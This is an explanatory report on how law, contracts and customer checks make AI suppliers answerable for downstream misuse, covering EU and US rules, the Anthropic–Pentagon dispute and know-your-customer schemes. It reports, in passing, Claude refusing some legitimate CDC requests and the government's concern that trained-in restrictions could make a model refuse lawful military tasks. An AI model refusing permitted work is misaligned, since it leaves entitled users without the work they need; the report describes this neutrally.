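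Article 53 of the Act separately requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it documentation that explains the model's abilities and limits and includes its acceptable-use policy. Open-weight models are largely exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to find out what each downstream firm does with its model.

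Regulators enforce the Act with fines, and it gives victims no right to damages. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay to December 2027 for uses such as policing.

The Digital Services Act exempts hosts, meaning firms that store information for customers, such as cloud companies, from liability that national law might impose. The exemption lasts as long as the host has no actual knowledge of illegal content or activity and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make it apparent. A host that finds out keeps the exemption if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access. A complaint gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal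 examination. EU countries may not impose a general duty to monitor. The exemption fits stored files well, but it is unsettled whether it covers answers that a model generates, for much the same reason as under Section 230.

The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a stronger claim. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems supplied over the internet, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness or knowledge. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product did not meet a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a victim can also claim against a developer whose model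 another company built into its product. Rented servers fit the definitions of "product" and "component" less easily.

The directive limits claims over misuse in two ways. It compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, so a breach of privacy does not count on its own. The product must also have been less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, and a tool isn't defective merely because a criminal used it. But if an outsider exploits a real defect, such as a security hole, the outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Commission proposed a companion directive on AI and fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025.

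The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which obliges large companies to look for human rights abuses among their business partners, does not fill the remaining gap. It mostly concerns suppliers. On the customers' side it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a company's products on its behalf, so it has never covered a customer's use of a cloud service or model. Amendments adopted in early 2026 narrowed it further. It now applies only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that turnover in the EU, and only from July 2029. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue.

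### Bills and state laws since 2025

American lawmakers are moving in both directions at once. Some proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones.
- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.
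- The CLAIM Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Other proposals would protect developers, or combine new duties with protection. The RISE Act, another 2025 Senate bill, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about those models. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators discussed a similar combination in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic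 Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

All of these were still proposals in early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who will control both chambers, are preparing new bills that include company liability.

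A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and leave enforcement to the state. Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, limits suppliers' liability for what their customers do. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm, among other things, but it does not hold a defendant liable when another person puts the system to a forbidden use, an exemption many suppliers would gladly accept as a national rule.

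### Can it be safer not to look?

If a supplier is liable only when it knows about misuse, each check on its customers may create evidence against it. In 1995, for example, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards. A rival that did no screening had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, largely to remove this penalty for moderating content.

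The rules that apply to AI suppliers today create the problem to different degrees.

| Rule | How knowledge counts | What monitoring does to the supplier's legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| US aiding and abetting | The supplier must knowingly give substantial help | Raises it if the supplier finds a specific wrong and goes on helping |
| US contributory copyright infringement | Knowledge alone is not enough | Changes little |
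| US negligence | A court asks what a reasonable firm would have foreseen | Can supply evidence of foreseeability, but also of care |
| EU hosting exemption | The host loses protection if it knows and fails to act | Raises it only if the host finds illegality and leaves it in place |
| EU product liability | Irrelevant to the basic claim | Lowers it if monitoring catches defects before they hurt anyone |

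Deliberate ignorance is not always a defence. At the hearing in the ISIS case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Justice Thomas asked about a man who lends a gun to a criminal friend, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what the friend will do with it. Twitter's lawyer answered that this would not be aiding and abetting. But in patent law, Ochoa explains, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that "willful blindness" can substitute for knowledge when a defendant believes there is a high probability of wrongdoing and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness or carelessness is not enough. If other courts borrowed this test, it would probably protect a cloud company that never reads customers' files for privacy reasons, but not one that switched off logging for a single suspicious account.

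Monitoring customers for misuse probably creates less legal risk than suppliers sometimes suggest, at least in the United States. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, a supplier that discovers misuse and does nothing may still win in court. The more serious problem is that a supplier gains so little by acting. Copyright law protects internet providers from liability if they have a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers, but Justice Sotomayor objected that a firm facing no realistic liability doesn't need that protection. She concluded that Cox was now free to stop sending warnings altogether.

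Legislators can change these incentives by protecting firms that look for violations. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith. The Texas law gives a defence to firms that discover their own violations through testing or complaints. Legislators can also increase the penalties for firms that don't look. Some senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to combat rogue AI agents and other harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

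Holding suppliers responsible for what reasonable checks would have revealed works best when the law also assures them that acting promptly on a discovery won't leave them worse off. Deciding which checks are reasonable is hard, because a broad duty could push suppliers to read every customer's prompts or drop any customer who looks risky. Some laws avoid this question by specifying the checks, as export-control rules increasingly do for rented chips.

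### What the journalists would have to prove

If the police force were American, the journalists' best claim would be against the force and its officers for an unconstitutional search. They could sue the contractor for the same violation only if it had acted jointly with the officers, and selling them software isn't enough to show that. A claim for aiding and abetting would depend on much the same facts as the OECD's test of contribution. The contractor would almost certainly win if it had sold an ordinary search tool, but the journalists would have a much better case if it had added contact-mapping at the force's request while knowing that the force did not obtain warrants. Negligence would be hard to claim in either case, because courts often refuse to compensate distress and lost privacy without physical injury.

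AWS and Anthropic would be safer still, because neither would have knowingly assisted the surveillance, even if AWS had stored the prompts unread. If a newspaper then exposed the surveillance and both companies kept providing their services, they would know about a specific wrong. They could still cite *Taamneh* to argue that continuing to provide a general service is not, by itself, culpable participation. The chip maker would face no risk of liability under any of these claims.

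In the EU, the contractor's duties would depend on what it sold the tool for. If it intended the tool for profiling people in criminal investigations, the tool would be high-risk, and the contractor would have a provider's duties once those rules apply, including keeping technical documentation, building in logs and giving instructions for use. If it sold a general search tool and the force used it for profiling, Article 25 could shift those duties to the force. Anthropic would have to give the contractor documentation about the model, but would not have to investigate the contractor's clients. The journalists would probably have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the harm was to their privacy and the tool worked as designed. Data-protection law would give them a more direct claim against the force and possibly the contractor.

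If the phone records were in AWS's storage, a complaint could end AWS's hosting exemption, but only if it made the illegality clear. A file of phone records looks the same whether or not the police had a warrant, so the journalists would need to attach something like a court's finding that the police had none. The contractor could simply have asked the police whether they had warrants. But under most of these rules, a contractor that asked, got no answer and delivered the tool anyway would be in a worse legal position than one that never asked.

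## How do a supplier's rules reach users behind a contractor?

A contract can give a supplier the right to police its customers even where the law doesn't require it to. But the police analyst in the invented case has no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's rules bind her only if the contractor includes them in its agreement with the force, and they can be enforced only if someone notices when she breaks them.

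### What the contracts contain

The supplier starts by attaching an acceptable-use policy, a list of restricted and forbidden uses, to its terms of service. Anthropic's policy, for example, restricts tracking people without their consent. The contractor accepts the policy along with the terms.

A flow-down clause obliges the buyer to impose the supplier's rules on its own customers. Strict versions are common in defence contracting and appear in some open-weight licences. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, requires anyone who passes the model on to bind the recipient to the same restrictions. Commercial AI terms tend to be looser, making the customer responsible for its users but letting it decide how to get them to follow the rules. A contractor that supplies the police, for example, might copy the policy into its agreement with them, or it might do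 nothing.

The table summarises 2025 wording from the standard terms of two model providers and two cloud platforms, which show the range of approaches. Companies revise these terms often.

| Supplier | What the customer owes for its own users | When the supplier may suspend service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer and users must both follow the usage policy | It reasonably believes that the customer or a user is breaking the rules |
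| OpenAI | Customer answers for everything done under its account, including through its own application | Legal need, a credible risk of harm, or repeated or material violations |
| AWS | Customer answers for its end users and must cut off any it finds breaking the rules | The use poses a security risk or could expose AWS to liability, among other reasons |
| Google Cloud | Customer must make sure its end users comply | The customer fails to correct a violation within 24 hours of a request, or sooner in an emergency |

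All four companies restrict resale, but a contractor that builds its own product on a model does not count as reselling it. None of them asks an ordinary customer for a standing list of the people or firms it serves. Anthropic comes closest, because its customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and use. Anthropic could ask the contractor which police forces are its customers, but would first need a reason to ask.

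An audit right lets a supplier inspect the buyer's records instead of relying on the buyer's answers. Most audit clauses in standard cloud and AI terms instead let the customer check how the supplier protects the customer's data. A supplier that wants to inspect a contractor's records generally has to negotiate for that right, and few would do so for a firm of thirty people.

Standard terms also rarely require a customer to log which user sent each request. Without that log, even an auditor with access to the contractor's office might be unable to trace a prompt to the analyst who sent it. A short clause requiring the log would probably improve accountability more than a longer list of forbidden uses.

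The supplier that wrote the policy may also be unable to see the prompts, as Anthropic is on Bedrock. Similarly, according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft ran the models, checked for abuse and kept the prompts from OpenAI. But when Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic ran the service and processed the requests itself. When the cloud company runs the model, the developer depends on another firm to notice when someone breaks its rules.

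### Where the rules stop

Anthropic could not sue the police force for breach of contract, because the force never promised it anything. Anthropic could act only against the contractor. If the contractor had left the usage policy out of its agreement with the police, it might have no contractual grounds to cut the force off, and would then have to choose between breaking that agreement and breaking its contract with Anthropic.

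Resellers also have commercial reasons not to name their customers. A reseller's customer list is its most valuable asset, and a supplier that obtained the list could approach those customers directly. Many resellers also promise their clients confidentiality. The supplier cannot enforce a usage policy against customers it doesn't know about, but it can refuse to sell to a reseller that won't name them, or it can require identity checks by a third party.

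States are the most difficult clients. A small business takes the standard terms or goes elsewhere, but a defence ministry can write its own terms and has other powers to use if the supplier refuses them. It can also run the model on a classified network, where the supplier's staff cannot see the logs. Microsoft did restrict an Israeli defence ministry unit in 2025, but that unit was using Microsoft's own cloud services, which gave Microsoft a control that Anthropic did not have over the US military.

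### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

In November 2024, Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies, spy agencies and police forces, announced that it would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies inside its own platform, running on AWS. The supply chain therefore ran through a model developer, a cloud company and an integrator before reaching the user, much as in the police case.

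The fullest public account of the arrangement is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought against the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor and had no further part in running it. It could not view prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

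The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits, which the court called purely contractual.

The Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nothing in the government's file identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

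### A question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said the military had used Claude during the operation. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the access came through Palantir. The model's role remained unclear and could have been anything from summarising documents to something much closer to the fighting. Anthropic would not confirm the use, but its spokesperson, quoted by WRGA News, said that every use of Claude had to comply with its policies and that the company worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance."

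Anthropic seems to have learned what it did about Claude's use in the raid by asking. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior official who said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used. Daily Sabah relays a version in which an employee asked *how* Claude had been used, which would suggest that Anthropic already knew or assumed that it had been. Neither version explains what prompted the question, but both are consistent with the technical evidence that Anthropic had no direct view into the system.

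Fortune (2026) reports that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. According to the California order, the government's file does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the department imposed any penalty, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it that the company had no objection.

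Anthropic asked its direct customer what a client had done with the product, which is about the mildest form of access monitoring there is. Any supplier with a usage policy and no logs would have to do the same. Anthropic lost its largest government client partly because it asked, and that will probably make other suppliers more reluctant to ask.

### "All lawful uses"

The dispute over terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use the model "for all lawful uses". According to the California order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, and that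 surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind, so a lawful use could expose far more about Americans than anyone had intended.

Michael gave a different account of what Anthropic wanted. He said its leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, and he described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, a commander would understandably object to phoning a software company in the middle of an operation.

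Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

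The Pentagon then used a flow-down clause of its own. In a memorandum, it told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence firms. These firms had to work out how far down the supply chain the ban applied. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

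In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the department said one of the two designations would not apply unless Anthropic was formally a subcontractor on a particular military project. It said contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. A ban on a supplier evidently raises the same problem as a supplier's usage policy, because somebody has to decide which uses further down the chain it covers.

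### Two rulings under two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won on almost everything in California. Judge Rita Lin's August ruling there concerned section 3252, a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that openly refusing a contract term does not make a company an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

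The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use, whereas section 3252 requires an adversary. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

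The majority's definition did not require a bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that it has no remote kill switch. The judges replied that it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. They also accepted that Hegseth could break completely with the company without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

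The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. In a filing quoted by MLex (2026), the government had likewise argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions" with different scopes and procedures. The courts' statements about motive are harder to reconcile. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court held that the department excluded the company because it rejected an essential contract term.

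Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Its piece highlights her point that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

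On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

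### Is a supplier that can say no a security risk?

The government has a serious argument even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Soldiers may rely on a model in situations where a refusal gets people killed, and they can't fully inspect the training that would produce the refusal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who conducts wars badly but have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy.

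This risk depends on the version of Claude. It looks small for a model already installed on a classified network, because the model doesn't change by itself, and in California the government did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic could not reach it. The argument is stronger for future versions, because the Pentagon will want upgrades and only Anthropic can train them. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government did not explain in its file why these tests would miss a hidden change. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other model whose workings are opaque.

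One refusal that the government cited repeatedly is also poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model built for the military. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and the California order records that Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it heard of it. The episode does show that a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct legitimate official work.

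The government did not always act as if it feared Anthropic. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that by the May hearing, officials were trying to adopt Anthropic's new model, Mythos, to counter cyber threats, while government lawyers argued that the company might cut off service.

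Anthropic's simplest reply was that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. Its lawyer said so at the hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another vendor. The government answered that its ordinary purchasing powers would not work when Anthropic was a subcontractor whose technology was hidden inside other companies' products. That is a real problem, and suppliers have the same one with users they cannot see. But Judge Lin pointed out that the original memorandum never mentioned the subcontractor problem, and that procurement rules already provide ways to exclude an unwanted subcontractor.

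The government was entitled to refuse Anthropic's terms, but calling those terms a security risk is much harder to justify. When a supplier writes its limits into a contract, the buyer can see them and go elsewhere. A supplier that trained the same limits into its model without telling the buyer would be far more dangerous to a commander, and the appeals ruling gives suppliers some reason not to disclose their limits.

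The ruling also affects who is held responsible when a model does harm. It applies only to federal purchases of information technology, so it does not stop a supplier from enforcing its policy against ordinary customers. But a company that wants federal business now has good reason to accept any lawful use, and doing so gives up the control that would justify holding it responsible for a use that is lawful but abusive. A regional police force could not designate the contractor a national-security risk for insisting on warrants. If a federal national-security agency wanted the same search tool and insisted on an "any lawful use" clause, the contractor would have to give up either the client or Claude, unless Anthropic agreed to change its policy.

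## How can a supplier find out who its customer really is?

Anthropic knew that its client was the Pentagon, but when a new customer signs up online, a supplier usually starts with only a company name, an email address and a payment card, any of which can be false or belong to somebody else. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the established way to find out more. Governments developed them to keep criminals out of banks, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts them for firms that rent out computing power.

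### From a company name to a customer file

A full check has seven steps, and the contractor from the police case is a useful customer to try them on.

The supplier first checks identity by collecting the company's legal name, registration number, address and directors, and comparing them with a government register. It also needs to know that the person opening the account acts for the company, so it may ask for a passport and a live photograph. The contractor, a genuine business with thirty employees, would pass these checks within minutes.

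The supplier next needs to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The control test matters because five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold. It can be hard to confirm what a customer says about its owners. The United States began collecting owners' names from companies in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

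The supplier then asks what the customer wants the service for, which is the most useful question in the police case. The contractor told AWS that it would search and summarise documents for public-sector clients. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers investigate a customer's sublessors, the firms that rent compute from it. If a model provider similarly asked which public bodies the contractor served, a truthful answer would put the police force's name on file. But a stated purpose is hard to verify. Egan and Heim point out that training and running a model can both take a lot of compute, and that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

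Screening compares the names of the company, its owners and its directors with government lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only with a licence. A name search misses a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) includes a September 2025 rule that closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. The government suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

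The supplier uses this information to rate the customer's risk, and investigates further if the rating is high. Egan and Heim's warning signs include ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. The contractor has none of these. A rating system copied from banking or export control would probably class it as low-risk, because such systems are designed to catch money launderers and foreign armies, not domestic police forces.

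Customers change, so the supplier repeats the checks at intervals and whenever something no longer matches its records, such as a sale of the company or a sudden jump in usage. It also records what it asked, what answers it got and why it approved the account, because a court or regulator may later want to know what it could have found out. For comparison, US banks generally keep identity records for five years after an account closes.

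Even a perfect file would describe the contractor, not the analyst who uses its tool.

### A threshold that spares almost everybody

Egan and Heim would keep the cost down by checking only customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. They suggested a threshold of about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models would have exceeded the threshold in 2023.

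A compute provider can apply this test without looking at the customer's data, because it bills by the hour and knows how fast its chips are. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An NVIDIA H100, a widely rented AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At that speed, the training would take 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 5.6 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 of these chips would reach that total in a little over three weeks at full speed. A business that rented eight chips for a year would use about 70,000 chip-hours, just over 1% of the threshold. Real training jobs rarely reach half of full speed, so a provider that counts rented hours will tend to check a customer before it has actually reached the threshold.

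A customer could avoid the checks by dividing its training among several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, and they ask the government for guidance on how competitors can do so without breaking antitrust law. The government would also have to revise the threshold regularly, because growing training budgets push more developers over a fixed threshold and better methods let a capable model fall below it.

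Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models already raise concerns about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they leave those to other safeguards. They also exclude the compute used to run finished models. This omission matters more now than in 2023, because a customer can do serious damage with agents built on a model that somebody else trained. Their threshold suits the problem they had in mind, a hostile military secretly building a leading model on rented American chips, but it would never apply to the police contractor.

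### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

Three months after Egan and Heim's paper, the US Commerce Department proposed checks on far more customers. US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. Crowell's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders signed by President Trump in January 2021 and President Biden in October 2023.

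The identification rules covered foreign customers and set no minimum purchase. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers connected from, and identified beneficial owners. They would also have had to work out which customers were foreign, which would have meant asking Americans too. The duty on resellers dealt directly with the accountability horizon, because a US provider would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and stop dealing with any that didn't.

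The proposal also required reports on large training runs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have to report any deal with a foreign person that it knew could result in a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. A provider would count as knowing if it was aware of a high probability of this, and the government could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. A provider that rented thousands of chips to a stranger therefore could not have avoided the duty by refusing to ask what they were for.

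Industry lawyers and trade groups objected mainly to the proposed rule's breadth. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the definition of cloud infrastructure covered services that relay internet traffic, speed up websites or translate website names into network addresses. It also lists audits and government approval of each identification programme among the burdens. Companies warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds and that criminals would sign up with stolen identities.

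The complaint about breadth is justified. A foreign student renting one small server would have faced the same identity check as a laboratory renting thousands of chips, and the government could have avoided this with a threshold like Egan and Heim's. The argument about stolen identities is sound for small accounts but weaker for large ones, because it is hard to spend tens of millions of dollars under a stolen name without leaving a trail.

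AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on training runs, but he left his own 2021 order on customer identification in place. In November 2026 the department instead issued a licence rule for chips in certain data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this licence rule depends partly on where a data centre's customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters.

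### How model providers check identity

Model providers introduced their own checks before a law required them. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require "organisation verification" for API access to some of its most advanced models. A person acting for the organisation submits a government identity document from a supported country, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder to open hundreds of false accounts and gives investigators a real person to trace. But it doesn't establish who owns the organisation, so a company that wanted to hide its involvement could pay an employee of a small, unremarkable firm to verify the account.

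Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Its main change, in September 2025, was to bar any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation itself operated. This resembles the suspended Entity List rule but applies even if the parent company isn't on any list. The threshold's weakness is that a Chinese parent with 49% and a friendly partner may have as much influence as one with 51%. Anthropic can also enforce the rule only if it can trace the shares.

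In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also used vetting to give some customers more access than the public gets. Their public models refuse many requests about hacking and biology, including legitimate ones from people who defend networks or develop drugs. Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February, individuals can prove their identity and companies can apply for whole teams to get fewer refusals on security work. In April OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research, only to organisations it had approved. The same month Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about a dozen named partners and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software.

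Vetting works better here than at ordinary sign-up, because the supplier has fewer applicants, can examine each one closely and can refuse by default. Applicants can also supply evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of published security research or a licensed laboratory. But the supplier approves an organisation or a named person, and other people can then gain access through them. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had used a contractor's access to get into the model, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Passports and employers' letters do not prove what a person intends, so a supplier still has reason to monitor how approved users behave.

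### What Megaspeed's ownership records left out

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how much a supplier can miss if it checks only who owns a customer's shares. Within two years, the company became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted advanced chips to China, which would violate export controls. Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

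In 2024 a search of Singapore's company register would have shown that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owned all of Megaspeed's shares. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that two Singapore citizens were the only listed officers of both companies. Neither company was on the Entity List at the time. Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) reports that auditors gave Megaspeed's accounts a clean opinion.

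Megaspeed's history was less reassuring. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games business, and changed its name and owner in March 2023. It changed owner again that November, when Swiftdata was only weeks old. Megaspeed's assets then rose from $33 million to almost $3 billion in a year. When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, she found an interior design firm whose co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and knew neither company. No check at the start of the relationship would have caught this, because Swiftdata registered that address only in April 2026, but a repeat check could have.

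The register may not have shown who was running Megaspeed. AsiaOne cites media reports that Alice Huang left her role as managing director in November 2023, and the filings list only the two Singapore citizens. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed "CEO Alice Huang". If that title is correct, she was running the company without being listed as an officer.

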